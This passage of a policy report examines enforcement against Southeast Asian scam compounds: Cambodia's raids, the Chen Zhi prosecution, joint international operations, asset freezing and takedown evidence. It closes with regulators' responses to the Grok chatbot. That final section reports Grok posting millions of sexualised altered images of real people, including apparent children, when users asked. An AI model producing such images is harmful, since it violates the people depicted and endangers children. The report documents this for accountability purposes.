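China's police ministry reported receiving about 41,000 fraud suspects from northern Myanmar in 2023. Chinese courts later sentenced several members of the families to death. China had no power to arrest anyone in Kokang, but it got the suspects because those who controlled the territory had their own reasons to hand them over. This took a war, so the case is a poor model for a government that only wants to stop fraud.

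In early 2025, Thailand put pressure on the compounds around Myawaddy by cutting the electricity, fuel and internet it supplied to parts of Myanmar across the border. It needed nobody's consent because the supplies came from Thai territory. China, Thailand and Myanmar then led a joint crackdown, according to Dawn. UNODC (2025) recorded that thousands of workers left the compounds and were stranded at the border with no way home.

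The Karen Border Guard Force also protected KK Park, one of the main sites. KK Park was still operating eight months after the releases, when Myanmar's army announced that it had cleared the site. Loughlin cites credible accounts that the bosses had advance warning and left before the gates were opened. More than 1,500 people fled to Thailand, and others went to different compounds.

### Cambodia's year of raids

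Cambodia's government has far more control over its territory than Myanmar's. On 4 July 2025 Prime Minister Hun Manet signed a nine-point order telling provincial officials, police, courts and the gambling regulator to act against online scams. Officials who failed to act could face a performance review and lose their posts, according to Khaosod English's *Cambodia vowed to fire officials who failed to stop scam centres* (2026).

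In March 2026 the Cambodian government announced that activity in the compounds had halved since January. It said more than 210,000 suspected foreign scammers had left voluntarily since the previous June and police had arrested and deported another 30,000, as DW's *Has Cambodia really cut cybercrime by half?* (2026) reported. By 22 June it had shut more than 400 sites and prosecuted 1,761 defendants, according to the state news agency (Agence Kampuchea Presse's *PM Calls for Unrelenting Crackdown on Online Scams* (2026)). On 27 August Chhay Sinarith, the minister in charge, told foreign diplomats that there were "currently no online scam compounds remaining in the country", but Reuters' *Cambodia says no online scam compounds remain, experts skeptical* (2026) reported that outside experts were skeptical. By then the government had closed over 700 sites and was holding more than 3,400 suspects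 of 29 nationalities awaiting trial, according to CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026).

These totals are hard to interpret because the government counted about 400 closures in the eighteen months to June and some 300 more in the next nine weeks. Either the police began closing sites much faster or they began counting smaller ones. A September breakdown in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Royal Government Vows Complete Eradication of Online Scams* (2026) lists 86 "major" compounds and 663 other locations, which supports the second explanation.

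If 240,000 suspected scammers left or were deported by March, that is more than twice the 100,000 people the UN estimated in 2023 were trapped in Cambodian compounds. The larger figure may include willing workers, or foreigners who left for other reasons. If it is accurate, even the 3,400 suspects in custody in August equaled less than 2% of those who had gone. The government did not arrest most of the workforce, and it has not explained where they went.

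Outsiders cannot check each closure because Cambodia has not published a full list of raided sites, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026). The best independent check is Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026), which covers July 2025 to April 2026. Amnesty had identified 86 compounds, and its researchers visited 75 of them between June and December 2025. They interviewed 73 people held at 20 compounds during the crackdown, read rescue groups' records, compared satellite images, and worked out where videos of raids were filmed. They counted a state intervention wherever they found credible evidence that police or other officials had entered a site to rescue people, make arrests or investigate.

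Amnesty found such evidence at 24 of the 86 compounds, or 28 percent. At seven others, it recorded mass escapes or releases with no reports of police being present. Abuse continued at three of the 24 after officials had been there. In at least four instances, managers moved workers before the police arrived, which suggests somebody had warned them.

The 28 percent figure is imprecise because Amnesty's 86 sites were compounds at some point between 2022 and 2026, so a few may have had nobody left to raid by July 2025. Amnesty also accepts that police probably visited sites without its knowledge. The findings are strong evidence that enforcement was patchy in the first ten months and that some police colluded with managers. But the research stopped four months before the government declared victory, so the findings do not show whether any large compound remained in August. The government rejected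 the report, citing its continuing enforcement and the difficulty of fighting transnational networks, according to Interaksyon's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centers still operating despite crackdowns* (2026).

Later reporting supports the government's account of the closures but otherwise mostly supports its critics. Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to run an anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, agreed in September that the government had closed most of the large compounds, but told the Associated Press that it had done "comparably little" against the criminal organisations or the Cambodian elites who protected them (ABC News, *Cambodia says it has dismantled scam compounds*, 2026). The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reported in October that police had arrested hardly any of the powerful people whom the United States had linked to the scams.

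The government revoked or suspended 25 casino licences during the campaign. But according to Amnesty, the gambling regulator also approved plans in December 2025 and January 2026 for at least 16 new casinos directly linked to known scam compounds.

In March 2026, Hun Manet outlined a tougher law that would hold landlords and recruiters responsible, with fines of up to $1,000 per illegal worker. UNODC estimated the industry's profits at just under $40 billion a year, and Bruno puts its workforce at 300,000 or more. These figures imply a profit of up to about $130,000 a year per worker, so an operator could cover the landlord's fine for each worker with roughly three days' profit from that worker.

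### Who got Chen Zhi, and who got his bitcoin

The most important prosecution began in the United States, where prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Chen Zhi in October 2025. It accused him of directing compounds that used forced labour and of laundering billions of dollars. His lawyers deny any wrongdoing. Chen, a Chinese-born Cambodian citizen, chaired the Prince Group, a conglomerate with a bank and a supermarket chain. He had advised both Hun Manet and his father, the former prime minister Hun Sen.

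The United States and Britain, which opened the case, used powers over things within their own reach. The US Treasury sanctioned 146 people and companies linked to the group, and Britain froze property in London. American investigators also seized about 127,000 bitcoins, then worth around $14 billion, roughly a third of UNODC's estimate of the whole industry's annual profit. A forfeiture case is a claim against property, so a US court can hear it while the owner is abroad.

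Convicting Chen in the United States was difficult because American federal courts do not normally start a criminal trial without the defendant. The United States has no extradition treaty with Cambodia, but China does. In January 2026, after a joint investigation, Cambodian authorities arrested Chen and sent him to China. They had revoked his Cambodian citizenship the month before, so they were not handing over one of their own nationals. His lawyers were still fighting the American case as of June 2026, according to *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (Mahtani, 2026).

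The United States therefore holds a fortune and has indicted Chen, but does not have him in custody. If it wins the forfeiture case, it can use the money to repay victims, which matters more to most of them than a prison sentence. The bookkeeper might have a claim if somebody could trace her $80,000 to one of Chen's wallets. But American prosecutors lost the chance to get his evidence. Facing decades in prison, he might have traded what he knew about Cambodian officials for a shorter sentence.

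China has Chen, so it controls the charges against him and how much of his story becomes public. It can punish him for harm to Chinese victims, who were among the compounds' main targets. It doesn't have his bitcoins, but it may try to claim them. Yicai Global's *Tianjin Court to Hear USD5 Billion Crypto Asset Confiscation Case* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a court in Tianjin accepted a case over nearly 62,000 bitcoins linked to Qian Zhimin, a Chinese fraud suspect serving a sentence in Britain. British police had seized those coins, and a Chinese judgment would not by itself oblige Britain to give them up. A Chinese order about Chen's coins would not by itself be binding in New York either. Chen's coins would be worth about $10 billion at the October price in the Tianjin case.

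Cambodia pleased China, its closest ally, and avoided a public American trial of a man who had advised two of its prime ministers. A reasonable guess is that officials chose China for that reason. The case also set off a run on Prince Bank, and the government had to issue assurances to stop the panic spreading. Hun Manet told AFP that he had not known about the group's activities.

Chen's fall probably affected the wider industry more than any single raid did. Mahtani reports that China then extradited several other alleged bosses from Cambodia whom researchers had thought untouchable, and that their companies' compounds emptied quickly. But these bosses were Chinese, and no foreign government had both a strong claim on the Cambodians who rented them land or sold them protection and the leverage to have those Cambodians handed over.

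### Did the industry move, shrink or hide?

Displacement occurs when enforcement moves crime to another place, method or target instead of ending it. The best evidence of displacement comes from Thanh Hoa province in Vietnam, where police charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese person in October 2026. Le (2026) describes the indictment in *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread*. The group rented a hotel from June 2026 and ran romance scams on people in Japan, China, Taiwan, the United States, India and South Korea, using equipment and data from Cambodia.

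The Thanh Hoa group also avoided hiring Vietnamese staff or targeting Vietnamese victims. With no local complainants, Vietnamese police were less likely to hear about the operation. This exploited divided jurisdiction, because the police who received complaints had no authority at the hotel.

The Thanh Hoa group took nearly $2 million from its victims. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese anti-scam investigator, told Le that a team of 15 could set up in Vietnam for less than $4,000 because sellers on Telegram offer scripts, stolen data and money laundering. At the Thanh Hoa group's rate, 15 people would earn that back in about two days. Seizing a small team's phones and laptops therefore does it little lasting harm unless police also arrest the people or freeze the money.

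Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for alleged cybercrime between January and May 2026, most of them Chinese, Vietnamese and Indian. Authorities and researchers there blamed syndicates moving from Cambodia and Myanmar, drawn by easy visas and weak enforcement. This is weaker evidence than the Vietnamese case, because the arrests don't show where the suspects had been before, and a rise in arrests can also mean that police are looking harder.

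Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst, examined 4,991 job advertisements posted on Telegram channels between 2023 and 2026 for a report called *Cutting the Grass, not the Root*. Recruitment for scam work in Cambodia has continued, according to Le, and the channels now advertise jobs in other countries as well. In late October 2026, two months after the government's declaration, a channel for Cambodian jobs advertised 12-hour night shifts in Pakistan for $4,000 to $5,000 a month. The same recruiter wanted a "real model" in Vietnam and another in Malaysia, probably to appear on video calls.

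However, advertisements measure attempts to hire, not the number of people working. A syndicate that loses staff may advertise more while earning less. Telegram channels also close and reopen, so a change in the number of advertisements may reflect which channels an analyst could still see. Advertisements are therefore better evidence of where recruiters are looking than of the industry's size.

The spread abroad also began before Cambodia's campaign. UNODC reported in April 2025 that syndicates were moving into Africa, South Asia, the Middle East and some Pacific islands. Benedikt Hofmann, its acting regional representative, attributed this to the industry's growth and to hedging against future crackdowns. BOOM reported that raids in Nigeria in late 2024 and early 2025 had already found East and Southeast Asians running cybercrime rings. A new office in Lagos could therefore be one that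 a syndicate would have opened even without the campaign.

Other operations seem to have stayed in Cambodia and become less visible. INTERPOL analyst Stephanie Baroud told the Miami Herald (2026) that compounds were splitting into smaller operations, some in residential areas. Hun Manet acknowledged in September that syndicates were trying to do this.

If police empty a compound of 1,000 workers, the managers could take everyone abroad, keep 300 and let the rest go home, or move all 1,000 into 50 rented houses nearby. An observer would probably see the following in each case.

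| What an observer can check | All 1,000 work abroad | 300 still work, 700 go home | All 1,000 work from 50 houses nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old compound | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Job advertisements | Mention new countries | Probably fewer | Little change |
| Arrests in other countries | Probably rise | Little change | Little change |
| Victims' losses | Little change | Probably fall | Little change |

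Governments mostly publicise the empty building, which looks the same whether the scam industry has shrunk, moved or gone into hiding. Only victims' losses help much in telling these outcomes apart, and even losses can mislead, since 300 workers with good AI tools might steal as much as 1,000 did before. Analysts could distinguish the outcomes better by comparing the cryptocurrency wallets and internet addresses in victims' complaints before and after a raid, but those complaints are spread among the police forces that received them.

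No published figure shows that total losses have fallen. UNODC's estimate rose between 2023 and 2025, but the 2025 total covers only the first six months of Cambodia's campaign, before most of the closures, so it can't show whether the later raids worked. Officials claimed that activity halved in early 2026 but didn't explain how they measured it. Judging by the physical evidence, Cambodia probably has far fewer people in large compounds than it had in mid-2025. The amount of fraud the closures prevented worldwide is unknown.

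Even if all the fraud moved elsewhere, fewer people might be enslaved, because a team of 15 in a rented flat has less need for guards and high walls. Le reports that recruiters increasingly hire people who apply willingly, out of desperation or for the pay, instead of using trafficking victims. That would help workers but not the bookkeeper. If her caller had moved from Cambodia to a hotel in Vietnam, a Canadian request to Cambodia about him would now be with the wrong government.

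### What happened to the workers

A young East African woman whom Amnesty calls Winta was 16 when traffickers took her to Asia with the promise of a job on a cruise ship. She spent seven years in compounds in Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia. In early 2026 managers moved her across Cambodia, telling her the police were coming. At the new site they handcuffed and beat her. They later abandoned her outside the town of Poipet, where police photographed her and threatened to take her back to the compound unless she left the area.

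Amnesty interviewed 73 survivors and judged that all of them met the legal definition of a trafficking victim, but none had been officially recognized as one. Cambodia's 2015 guidelines tell officials to presume that a possible victim is a trafficking victim until they have investigated. Instead, officials generally treated people leaving the compounds as foreigners who had overstayed their visas.

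Amnesty mostly interviewed people who had asked for help or were known to rescue groups, so its interviews do not show what share of all workers were captives. Cambodian authorities have said that very few suspects were held against their will, according to Interaksyon's *Cambodia is vowing to ‘rid’ the country of scam compounds*. Even if most suspects were there voluntarily, officials would still need to interview people individually to find those who were not.

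Mahtani reports that Cambodia charges $10 for each day of overstay, so a scam compound worker whose visa ran out two years ago owes about $7,300. People without victim status cannot get travel help from bodies such as the UN's International Organization for Migration, according to Freedom Collaborative's *Cambodia’s scam compound crackdown exposes a protection bottleneck*. A ticket to some African countries can cost more than $2,000. Cambodia's only shelter for scam compound victims has room for 100 people and had a waiting list of hundreds in June. The interior ministry told Mahtani that the authorities had repatriated workers "with the utmost care".

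This treatment also damages investigations. A worker can identify managers, say which officials visited, hand over photographs and explain how the money moved. Winta could be a witness in three countries. Bruno argues that governments should see protecting victims as a way to gather intelligence as well as a humanitarian duty. But a witness who fears a fine, detention or prosecution has good reason to stay quiet, and one who does come forward may be in Uganda and hard to find by the time a prosecutor has questions.

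Nobody has counted the cases that failed for lack of such witnesses. But the study of romance baiting drew its detailed account of the compounds from only 145 insiders, so police could have learned much more by interviewing even a small fraction of the 240,000 people said to have left Cambodia.

Some workers will go back to the scams. Taylor told Le that compound bosses have tried to recruit stranded workers who already have the skills. Some Ugandans who had returned home in debt later took jobs with Chinese bosses in Madagascar. Each time a syndicate hires one of these trained workers, prosecutors lose a witness.

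### Which obstacle mattered most

In Cambodia, the main obstacle was a lack of political will. The government had legal power over every compound on its soil, and it had evidence. In August 2022, officials investigated the first Cambodian compound where Winta was held, after a mass escape in which a young man died, but managers were still running it more than three years later. Amnesty published details of 53 compounds in June 2025 and sent the government precise locations again in April 2026. The police also had the basic capacity to act, since they closed hundreds of sites within about a year of being told to.

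The timing also suggests that enforcement depended on political will. Police had long known about scam operations on Bokor mountain, according to Amnesty, but acted only after a South Korean man's death there attracted wide publicity. Chen was one of the best-connected men in the country until the United States indicted him, and three months later he was on his way to China. Most experts DW consulted also thought Cambodia lacked motivation more than capability.

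A shortage of skilled investigators may explain some of the missing prosecutions, but it doesn't explain why a regulator approved casinos at known compounds. Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* lists limited policing in the areas where compounds cluster, and lax regulation of cryptocurrency, among the reasons the industry grew. Closing a building is also easier than proving who owns it. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (2026), a body of governments that fights financial crime, describes complex business structures that hide the people in charge. But the United States had already named many of the suspects, and Asialink's *Cambodia’s crackdown on scams needs a concrete and durable strategy* lists six governments, including China, Japan and the United States, that had worked with Cambodia on the problem.

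In Myanmar, the army does not fully control the border areas, so even a sincere order from the capital might have changed little at KK Park, where power lay with a militia that relied on income from the compounds. The authorities in Laos seem to have had control but little wish to use it. They gave scam operators in the Golden Triangle zone until 25 August 2024 to leave, which gave them time to prepare. The raids caught mainly low-level staff, and Zhao kept the zone.

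The Philippines shows how much a willing government can do. It banned the offshore gambling companies that had sheltered scam operations, carried out repeated raids and prosecuted local officials. One of them, Alice Guo, who had been mayor of a town with a large compound, received a life sentence in November 2025. Loughlin calls this the region's most successful enforcement. Even there, many operators went underground or reopened under new names.

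Jurisdictional fragmentation made raids depend on the host governments' willingness to act, because no other state could lawfully raid a compound without their consent. When a host was reluctant, foreign governments acted on what they controlled themselves, such as Thailand's power lines, London property and the American financial system. Those measures work best against large, rich targets. A team of 15 in a Vietnamese hotel has no conglomerate to sanction or London property to freeze. The Vietnamese authorities were willing to prosecute such a group once they found it, but the victims who could have alerted them were in Japan, India and the United States.

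## What do joint international operations achieve?

In the Thanh Hoa case, the complaints and the power to raid the hotel were in different countries. In a joint operation, police in several countries share what they know, agree on a plan, and each use their own powers on their own territory. This needs no new treaty, because nobody uses force abroad. Such operations have freed captives and intercepted some stolen money, but it is much less certain that they reduce fraud for more than a few weeks.

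### How an operation comes together

The work usually starts with matching complaints. Victims' reports lead police to most scam operations in the region, according to the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering's (APG) *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking Report* (2026), but someone has to connect those reports. In one Indian investigation, analysts noticed that complaints to the national portal named the same bank accounts and phone numbers. They tied 2,922 complaints to one laundering network, and police arrested 28 people in nine states. The network's handlers were in Cambodia and Sri Lanka, where Indian police could not arrest them.

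The countries then have to decide who will prosecute whom. If two of them build separate cases against the same person, they may compete for witnesses, and in many legal systems a conviction in one country can block a trial in the other. On 3 September 2026, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum agreeing to run parallel investigations, share information and discuss which country should bring each case (Greig, 2026, *US, Britain to coordinate on scam center takedowns*). A memorandum creates no new powers, so it helps only when both governments want the same result. No similar agreement covered Chen Zhi, who is in Chinese custody while the United States holds his bitcoins.

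APG's members mentioned legal limits on giving information to countries that use the death penalty, which can lead to several small investigations instead of one large one. These limits affect China, which has some of the best intelligence on the compounds and whose courts have sentenced compound bosses to death. The limits also protect suspects, and a government that abolished execution has good reason to keep them.

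Police try to make arrests in different places within a few days of each other, because a suspect who hears of a raid abroad can warn partners, wipe phones and move money. Technology companies act in the same period. Meta can close a Facebook account used in Ghana for breaking its terms of service, without a warrant or a mutual legal assistance (MLA) request, so companies can act across borders much faster than governments. But closing an account too early tips off the user, and deleting its contents without keeping a copy destroys evidence. No court reviews the closures, so a wrongly accused user has to rely mainly on the company's own appeals process.

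### The American Strike Force

The United States launched its Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025 to coordinate its agencies against compounds in Southeast Asia. The federal prosecutors' office in Washington, DC, leads it, with the FBI, the Secret Service and others, and it had more than 150 staff by March 2026. Within a few months it had frozen or seized more than $580 million in cryptocurrency, according to the US Department of Justice's *D.C. Scam Center Strike Force Seizures of Cryptocurrency from Chinese Transnational Criminals*. That is about 7 percent of the $8.6 billion that Americans reported losing to investment fraud in 2025, although some of the $580 million was probably stolen earlier, and freezing money doesn't return it to victims. Greig calls the action against Chen's Prince Group the Strike Force's biggest success, but prosecutors unsealed Chen's indictment a month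 before the Strike Force launched.

A smaller case better illustrates how the Strike Force works. American prosecutors charged two men, Huang Xing Shan and Jiang Wen Jie, over the Shunda compound in Myanmar, where trafficked workers defrauded Americans. According to Money Laundering News' *Scam Center Strike Force Targets Southeast Asian Scam Centers* (2026), the two tried to repeat the scheme at a compound in Cambodia after the authorities seized Shunda. The United States could not have arrested them itself, but Thai police did in 2026, as the men tried to return to Myanmar. The arrests were for immigration violations, which Thailand could prove without any American evidence.

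The Strike Force also joined a series of operations that Thai police and Meta had already begun. In the first "Joint Disruption Week", in December 2025, they shut down more than 59,000 Facebook accounts and pages, according to Nation Thailand's *ASCS hits scam networks in Joint Disruption Week crackdown* (2025). The second, in March, shut down 150,000 accounts and resulted in 21 arrests, according to Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026). The third began on 18 May under the Strike Force, with teams in Bangkok and Washington and police from Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. It removed 1.4 million accounts, according to Asia News Network's *Meta, Royal Thai Police crack down on online scams* (2026). The American announcement called the May operation "first-of-its-kind", although a Thai police commander counted it as the third.

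The largest joint operation so far took place in October 2026 and was the first to concentrate on West Africa. Britain's National Crime Agency hosted it in London, as the September memorandum had planned, though police had begun raids in Ghana the month before. *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation* (Starks, 2026) reported 28 arrests and the rescue of 117 trafficking victims. Meta removed more than 3.7 million accounts, groups and pages in West Africa, most of which targeted people in the United States and Britain. OpenAI, Google, Starlink and several cryptocurrency firms also took part.

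Investigators identified more than $11 million that they might be able to freeze. "Identifying the assets is the easy part," Matthew Floyd of the FBI told reporters. To seize money, investigators need evidence that the particular money came from a crime.

Political rivals can also work together when the offenders are in a third country. In April 2026 police from Dubai, the United States and China dismantled nine fraud centres and arrested almost 300 people, and Thai police arrested a leader of one of the syndicates, according to The National's *Almost 300 arrested in joint UAE US Chinese crackdown on financial crime* (2026).

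### Ninety-seven countries at once

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, cannot arrest anyone. It passes information between national forces, circulates alerts about suspects and sends specialists on request. Its Operation First Light, which China's Ministry of Public Security funds, targets fraud that relies on winning a victim's trust. The 2026 round ran from 15 January to 30 April in 97 countries and territories. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) reports 5,811 arrests, 31,014 blocked bank accounts and more than 142,000 identified victims.

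In Eswatini, police arrested 82 people and found a replica of a Brazilian police station, complete with uniforms. The group had posed as Brazil's Federal Police on video calls and persuaded people to transfer their money for "safekeeping". Eswatini's police had the legal power to act but lacked the capacity to examine the 240 devices they had seized, so they asked for help and INTERPOL sent a forensic team.

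First Light led to 3,950 arrests in 2024, according to OCCRP's *Thousands Arrested in Global Operation Targeting Cybercrime*, so arrests rose by 47 percent in two years. The money intercepted rose by 14 percent, from $257 million to $293 million. Neither increase shows whether police became better at this work, because the number of scams probably changed too. At the estimated 2025 rate of $442 billion a year worldwide, victims would lose about $128 billion in a period as long as the operation, and police intercepted about 0.2 percent of that.

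### Freezing money before it moves on

Most victims care more about recovering their money than about an arrest, and recovery depends most on speed. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, studied the compounds' finances in *Combating End-to-End Illicit Financial Flows Linked to Scam Compounds* (2026). According to Muncaster (2026), in *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds*, FATF concluded that the first 24 to 72 hours after a scam are critical for freezing and recovering funds. A mutual legal assistance (MLA) request usually takes 6 to 24 months, at least 60 times as long as 72 hours.

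Money leaves the first account much sooner than that. In another Indian case that APG describes, a network used 312 mule accounts, which belong to people who let criminals use them. The operators moved victims' money to cryptocurrency exchanges within 10 to 20 minutes of receiving it. After an hour or two, police may still be able to catch the money at a second bank or an exchange, but each transfer adds another company for them to contact, often in another country.

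Anti-scam centres shorten the chain of requests by putting police and banks together. Singapore opened one in June 2019, where they trace and freeze money in real time. Hong Kong has a similar centre. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), a paper on the discussions at the Coalition's October summit, credits both with stopping money before it leaves. If a victim calls soon enough, staff can check the receiving account, hold the balance and ask the next bank to do the same.

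Police can use I-GRIP, INTERPOL's stop-payment system, when a victim's money has been sent abroad. They send the details of the transfer to the receiving country, whose authorities try to block it under their own law. Like a preservation order, the block only holds the money in place, and any legal dispute over its return comes later. Criminals impersonating a supplier tricked a Singapore commodity trader into sending money abroad, and authorities in Singapore and Oman blocked $6.6 million of it. During First Light 2024, police intercepted $331,000 that a Spanish victim had sent to Hong Kong, according to INTERPOL's *USD 257 million seized in global police crackdown against online scams*.

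Singapore also leads FRONTIER+, an alliance of anti-scam units whose members include Hong Kong. FATF (2026) reports that police in 13 jurisdictions, working through the alliance, arrested over 2,100 people, froze more than 36,000 bank accounts and seized roughly S$28.2 million. If all the seized money came from those accounts, they held less than S$800 each on average. Most of the money that passed through them had probably left before police froze them.

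Published recovery rates for joint operations are low. Operation Red Card 2.0, which covered 16 African countries, recovered about a tenth of the losses that investigators linked to the scams, according to INTERPOL's *Major operation in Africa targeting online scams nets 651 arrests* (2026). *FATF Elevates Global Fraud Fight With New Standards and Virtual Asset Warnings*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, gives a similar share for an operation that used the FRONTIER platform.

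| Operation | Losses or money traced | Seized or recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Card 2.0, 16 African countries | $45 million | $4.3 million | About 10% |
| FRONTIER, 11 jurisdictions | €192 million | €17 million | About 9% |
| Indian network in nine states | ₹109.8 million | ₹8.5 million | About 8% |
| Indian network of 312 mule accounts | ₹128.2 million | ₹1.1 million | About 1% |

The Indian figures count only cash that police seized, and courts may later confiscate what remains in the 312 frozen accounts. Across all scams, only 4 percent of victims worldwide recover their losses, according to FATF's anti-fraud toolkit, but that is a share of victims and can't be compared directly with the shares of money in the table. Only two of the jurisdictions that answered APG's survey (12 percent) considered themselves successful at tracing and seizing the proceeds.

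All of these methods depend on a quick report. The Singapore firm lost money to someone impersonating its supplier, and it could expose the fraud by contacting the real supplier. The bookkeeper, however, believed she was helping someone she loved, and a victim in her position may defend the scammer to her own bank. If the bank or the messaging service could detect the scam before she did, the money could be frozen without waiting for her to report it.

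### What the totals measure

Arrests and deleted accounts are outputs, or things that police and companies did, while outcomes are changes in the harm, such as lower losses or fewer offenders starting again. Agencies mostly publish outputs because they can count them on the day of the announcement.

Account closures in joint operations rose from 59,000 in December 2025 to 3.7 million in October 2026, while arrests rose from 21 in March to 28 in October. Some of the increase in closures comes from the choice of region and from counting groups and pages as well as accounts. Meta also closes accounts between operations. Briefly's *Meta Disables 150K Accounts Linked to Southeast Asia Scam Centers* quotes Meta as having removed 10.9 million accounts tied to scam centres in 2025, so it would have removed many of the October accounts anyway. The effect of a closure depends on how fast a syndicate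 can replace the account, and a language model can now write the new profile and its first messages.

Arrests are a better measure, but what happens after them varies. During First Light, Palau deported 22 people who had run two scam centres from hotels. This rid Palau of the centres, but the people deported could join a team elsewhere unless another country prosecutes them. Freeing 117 people in the October operation was a result in itself, whether or not fraud fell.

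The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime wants partnerships to be judged "by outcomes: funds frozen, cases opened, assets recovered". Of these, only asset recovery is clearly an outcome for victims. A centre could open more cases and freeze more accounts every year while losses grew.

FATF warns against treating a fall in visible compounds as a decline in the networks or their money, according to Nagaland Post's *Cybercrime networks shift to mobile scam op* (2026). Call centres in the Philippines now have 20 to 300 workers on leased floors that they can leave quickly. An operation against one takes nearly as much planning as a raid on a large compound but removes far fewer people. FATF also found that countries are better at tracing money after a scam than at blocking the adverts, recruitment and phone numbers that come before it.

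### What happened to attacks after police closed the sellers

The best evidence on how long a takedown works comes from a different crime, the sale of attacks that flood a target's internet connection with traffic until it fails. The websites that sell these attacks are called "booters". *Booting the Booters* (Ben Collier, Daniel Thomas, Richard Clayton and Alice Hutchings, 2019) examines police action against them, using five years of attack records from decoy computers that booters tried to use in their attacks. The decoys recorded attacks whether or not the victims complained, so the data avoid the biggest weakness of fraud statistics, their reliance on victims' reports.

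One study modelled the weekly number of denial-of-service attacks, allowing for growth and seasonal patterns, and checked whether the number fell below the expected level after each police action. An FBI-led operation in December 2018 closed a group of booters (sites that sell these attacks) and included arrests, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Closing the main forum where booters advertised cut attacks for 13 weeks. Takedowns of single sites had much shorter effects, and widely reported court cases had no consistent effect.

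Police in several countries began a larger operation in December 2022 by seizing many booter sites at once. They later seized more in a second wave. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Anh Vu and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the sites in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but with 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, but for no more than about six weeks. Every site in the second wave came back, and that wave had little measurable effect on attacks.

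A one-third fall in attacks for ten weeks prevents about three weeks' worth of attacks. A fall of 20 to 40 percent for six weeks prevents between one and two and a half weeks' worth. These are real gains, but police would have to repeat the operation several times a year to keep attacks down, and the second wave suggests repeats may work less well.

Scam operations may not follow the same pattern. Many booter customers are casual buyers who can be frightened off, whereas a syndicate depends on fraud for its income and has more reason to rebuild. But a booter can return under a new web address within a day, while a compound that loses its managers and workers has to replace people. The effect could last for less or more time than it does with booters, and no published study of a scam operation has used a comparable design.

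The October operation quickly closed millions of accounts, most of which targeted Americans and Britons. Researchers could estimate its effect on fraud by comparing weekly complaints in those two countries before and after, using countries that the same networks rarely targeted as a control. The comparison would miss victims who never report, but it would still show any fall in fraud as long as reporting habits stayed the same.

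### What the more successful operations shared

In the operations that led to arrests or rescues, someone with local power took part and wanted a result. Ghana, Eswatini and Dubai made their own arrests, and Thailand arrested people wanted by the United States and Dubai. Joining an operation is not enough, since Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are all on INTERPOL's list of participants in First Light 2026.

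Local police could also often prove an offence, such as illegal gambling in Eswatini or an immigration violation in Thailand, without waiting for foreign evidence. These charges can lead to a short sentence or deportation unless a country with victims follows up with a fraud case.

Money was easier to save when the victim noticed quickly and the police already had a contact in the receiving country. Better-off partners often supplied the money, forensic staff or information from technology companies that others lacked. The booter studies found that combining arrests with the closure of many sites, or of the place where they advertise, had longer-lasting effects than closing one site at a time.

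These features come from operations that agencies chose to publicise. Police forces rarely announce a raid on an empty building or a freeze request that arrived too late, so it is hard to know how often operations with the same features fail.

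## What happened when many authorities pursued one AI product?

Police who pursue scam syndicates often cannot identify the culprits, or can identify them but not reach them. Neither problem arose with Grok, a chatbot from xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded and that his rocket company, SpaceX, now owns. According to a Virginia lawsuit described in Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026), Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025. People on Musk's social network, X, were soon replying to strangers' photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. The companies that ran Grok had money, and X had offices or subsidiaries in France, Ireland and Japan. The case therefore shows how much delay remains when authorities know from the first day whom to pursue.

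### Counting the images

The most cited estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted on X comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had sued in 2023. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted there between 29 December and 8 January. It classed roughly 65 percent as sexualised, which scales up to 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the last figure.

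*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material. CCDH's category was wider because it included people in swimwear and underwear, and some of those images may be legal in some countries. CCDH also did not look at users' requests, so its 3 million images include invented people and perhaps some people who had consented to the images.

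Other counts are lower. Bloomberg reported that one researcher counted 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour over 24 hours from 5 to 6 January, a rate that would give about 1.8 million in 11 days. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, examined 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found 30 of young or very young girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. The same share of CCDH's 4.6 million images would be about 7,000. Sexualised pictures of children on X therefore probably numbered between several thousand and the low tens of thousands.

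These counts leave out Grok's own website and app, where Wired found much more graphic material. AI Forensics recovered 800 items from them and judged that almost 10 percent showed very young, photorealistic people in sexual activity. That share can't be applied to everything Grok's website and app produced, because the 800 were only the items that researchers managed to recover.

### Who acted, and when

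French ministers reported Grok to prosecutors on 2 January, eight days after the start of AI Forensics' sample on 25 December 2025. The table also counts days from 25 December.

| Who acted | Law | Step | Days | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Rules on online content | Blocked Grok, 10 January | 16 | Lifted on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Communications law | Blocked Grok, 11 January | 17 | Lifted on 23 January |
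| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation into X, 12 January | 18 | Open, with no provisional decision |
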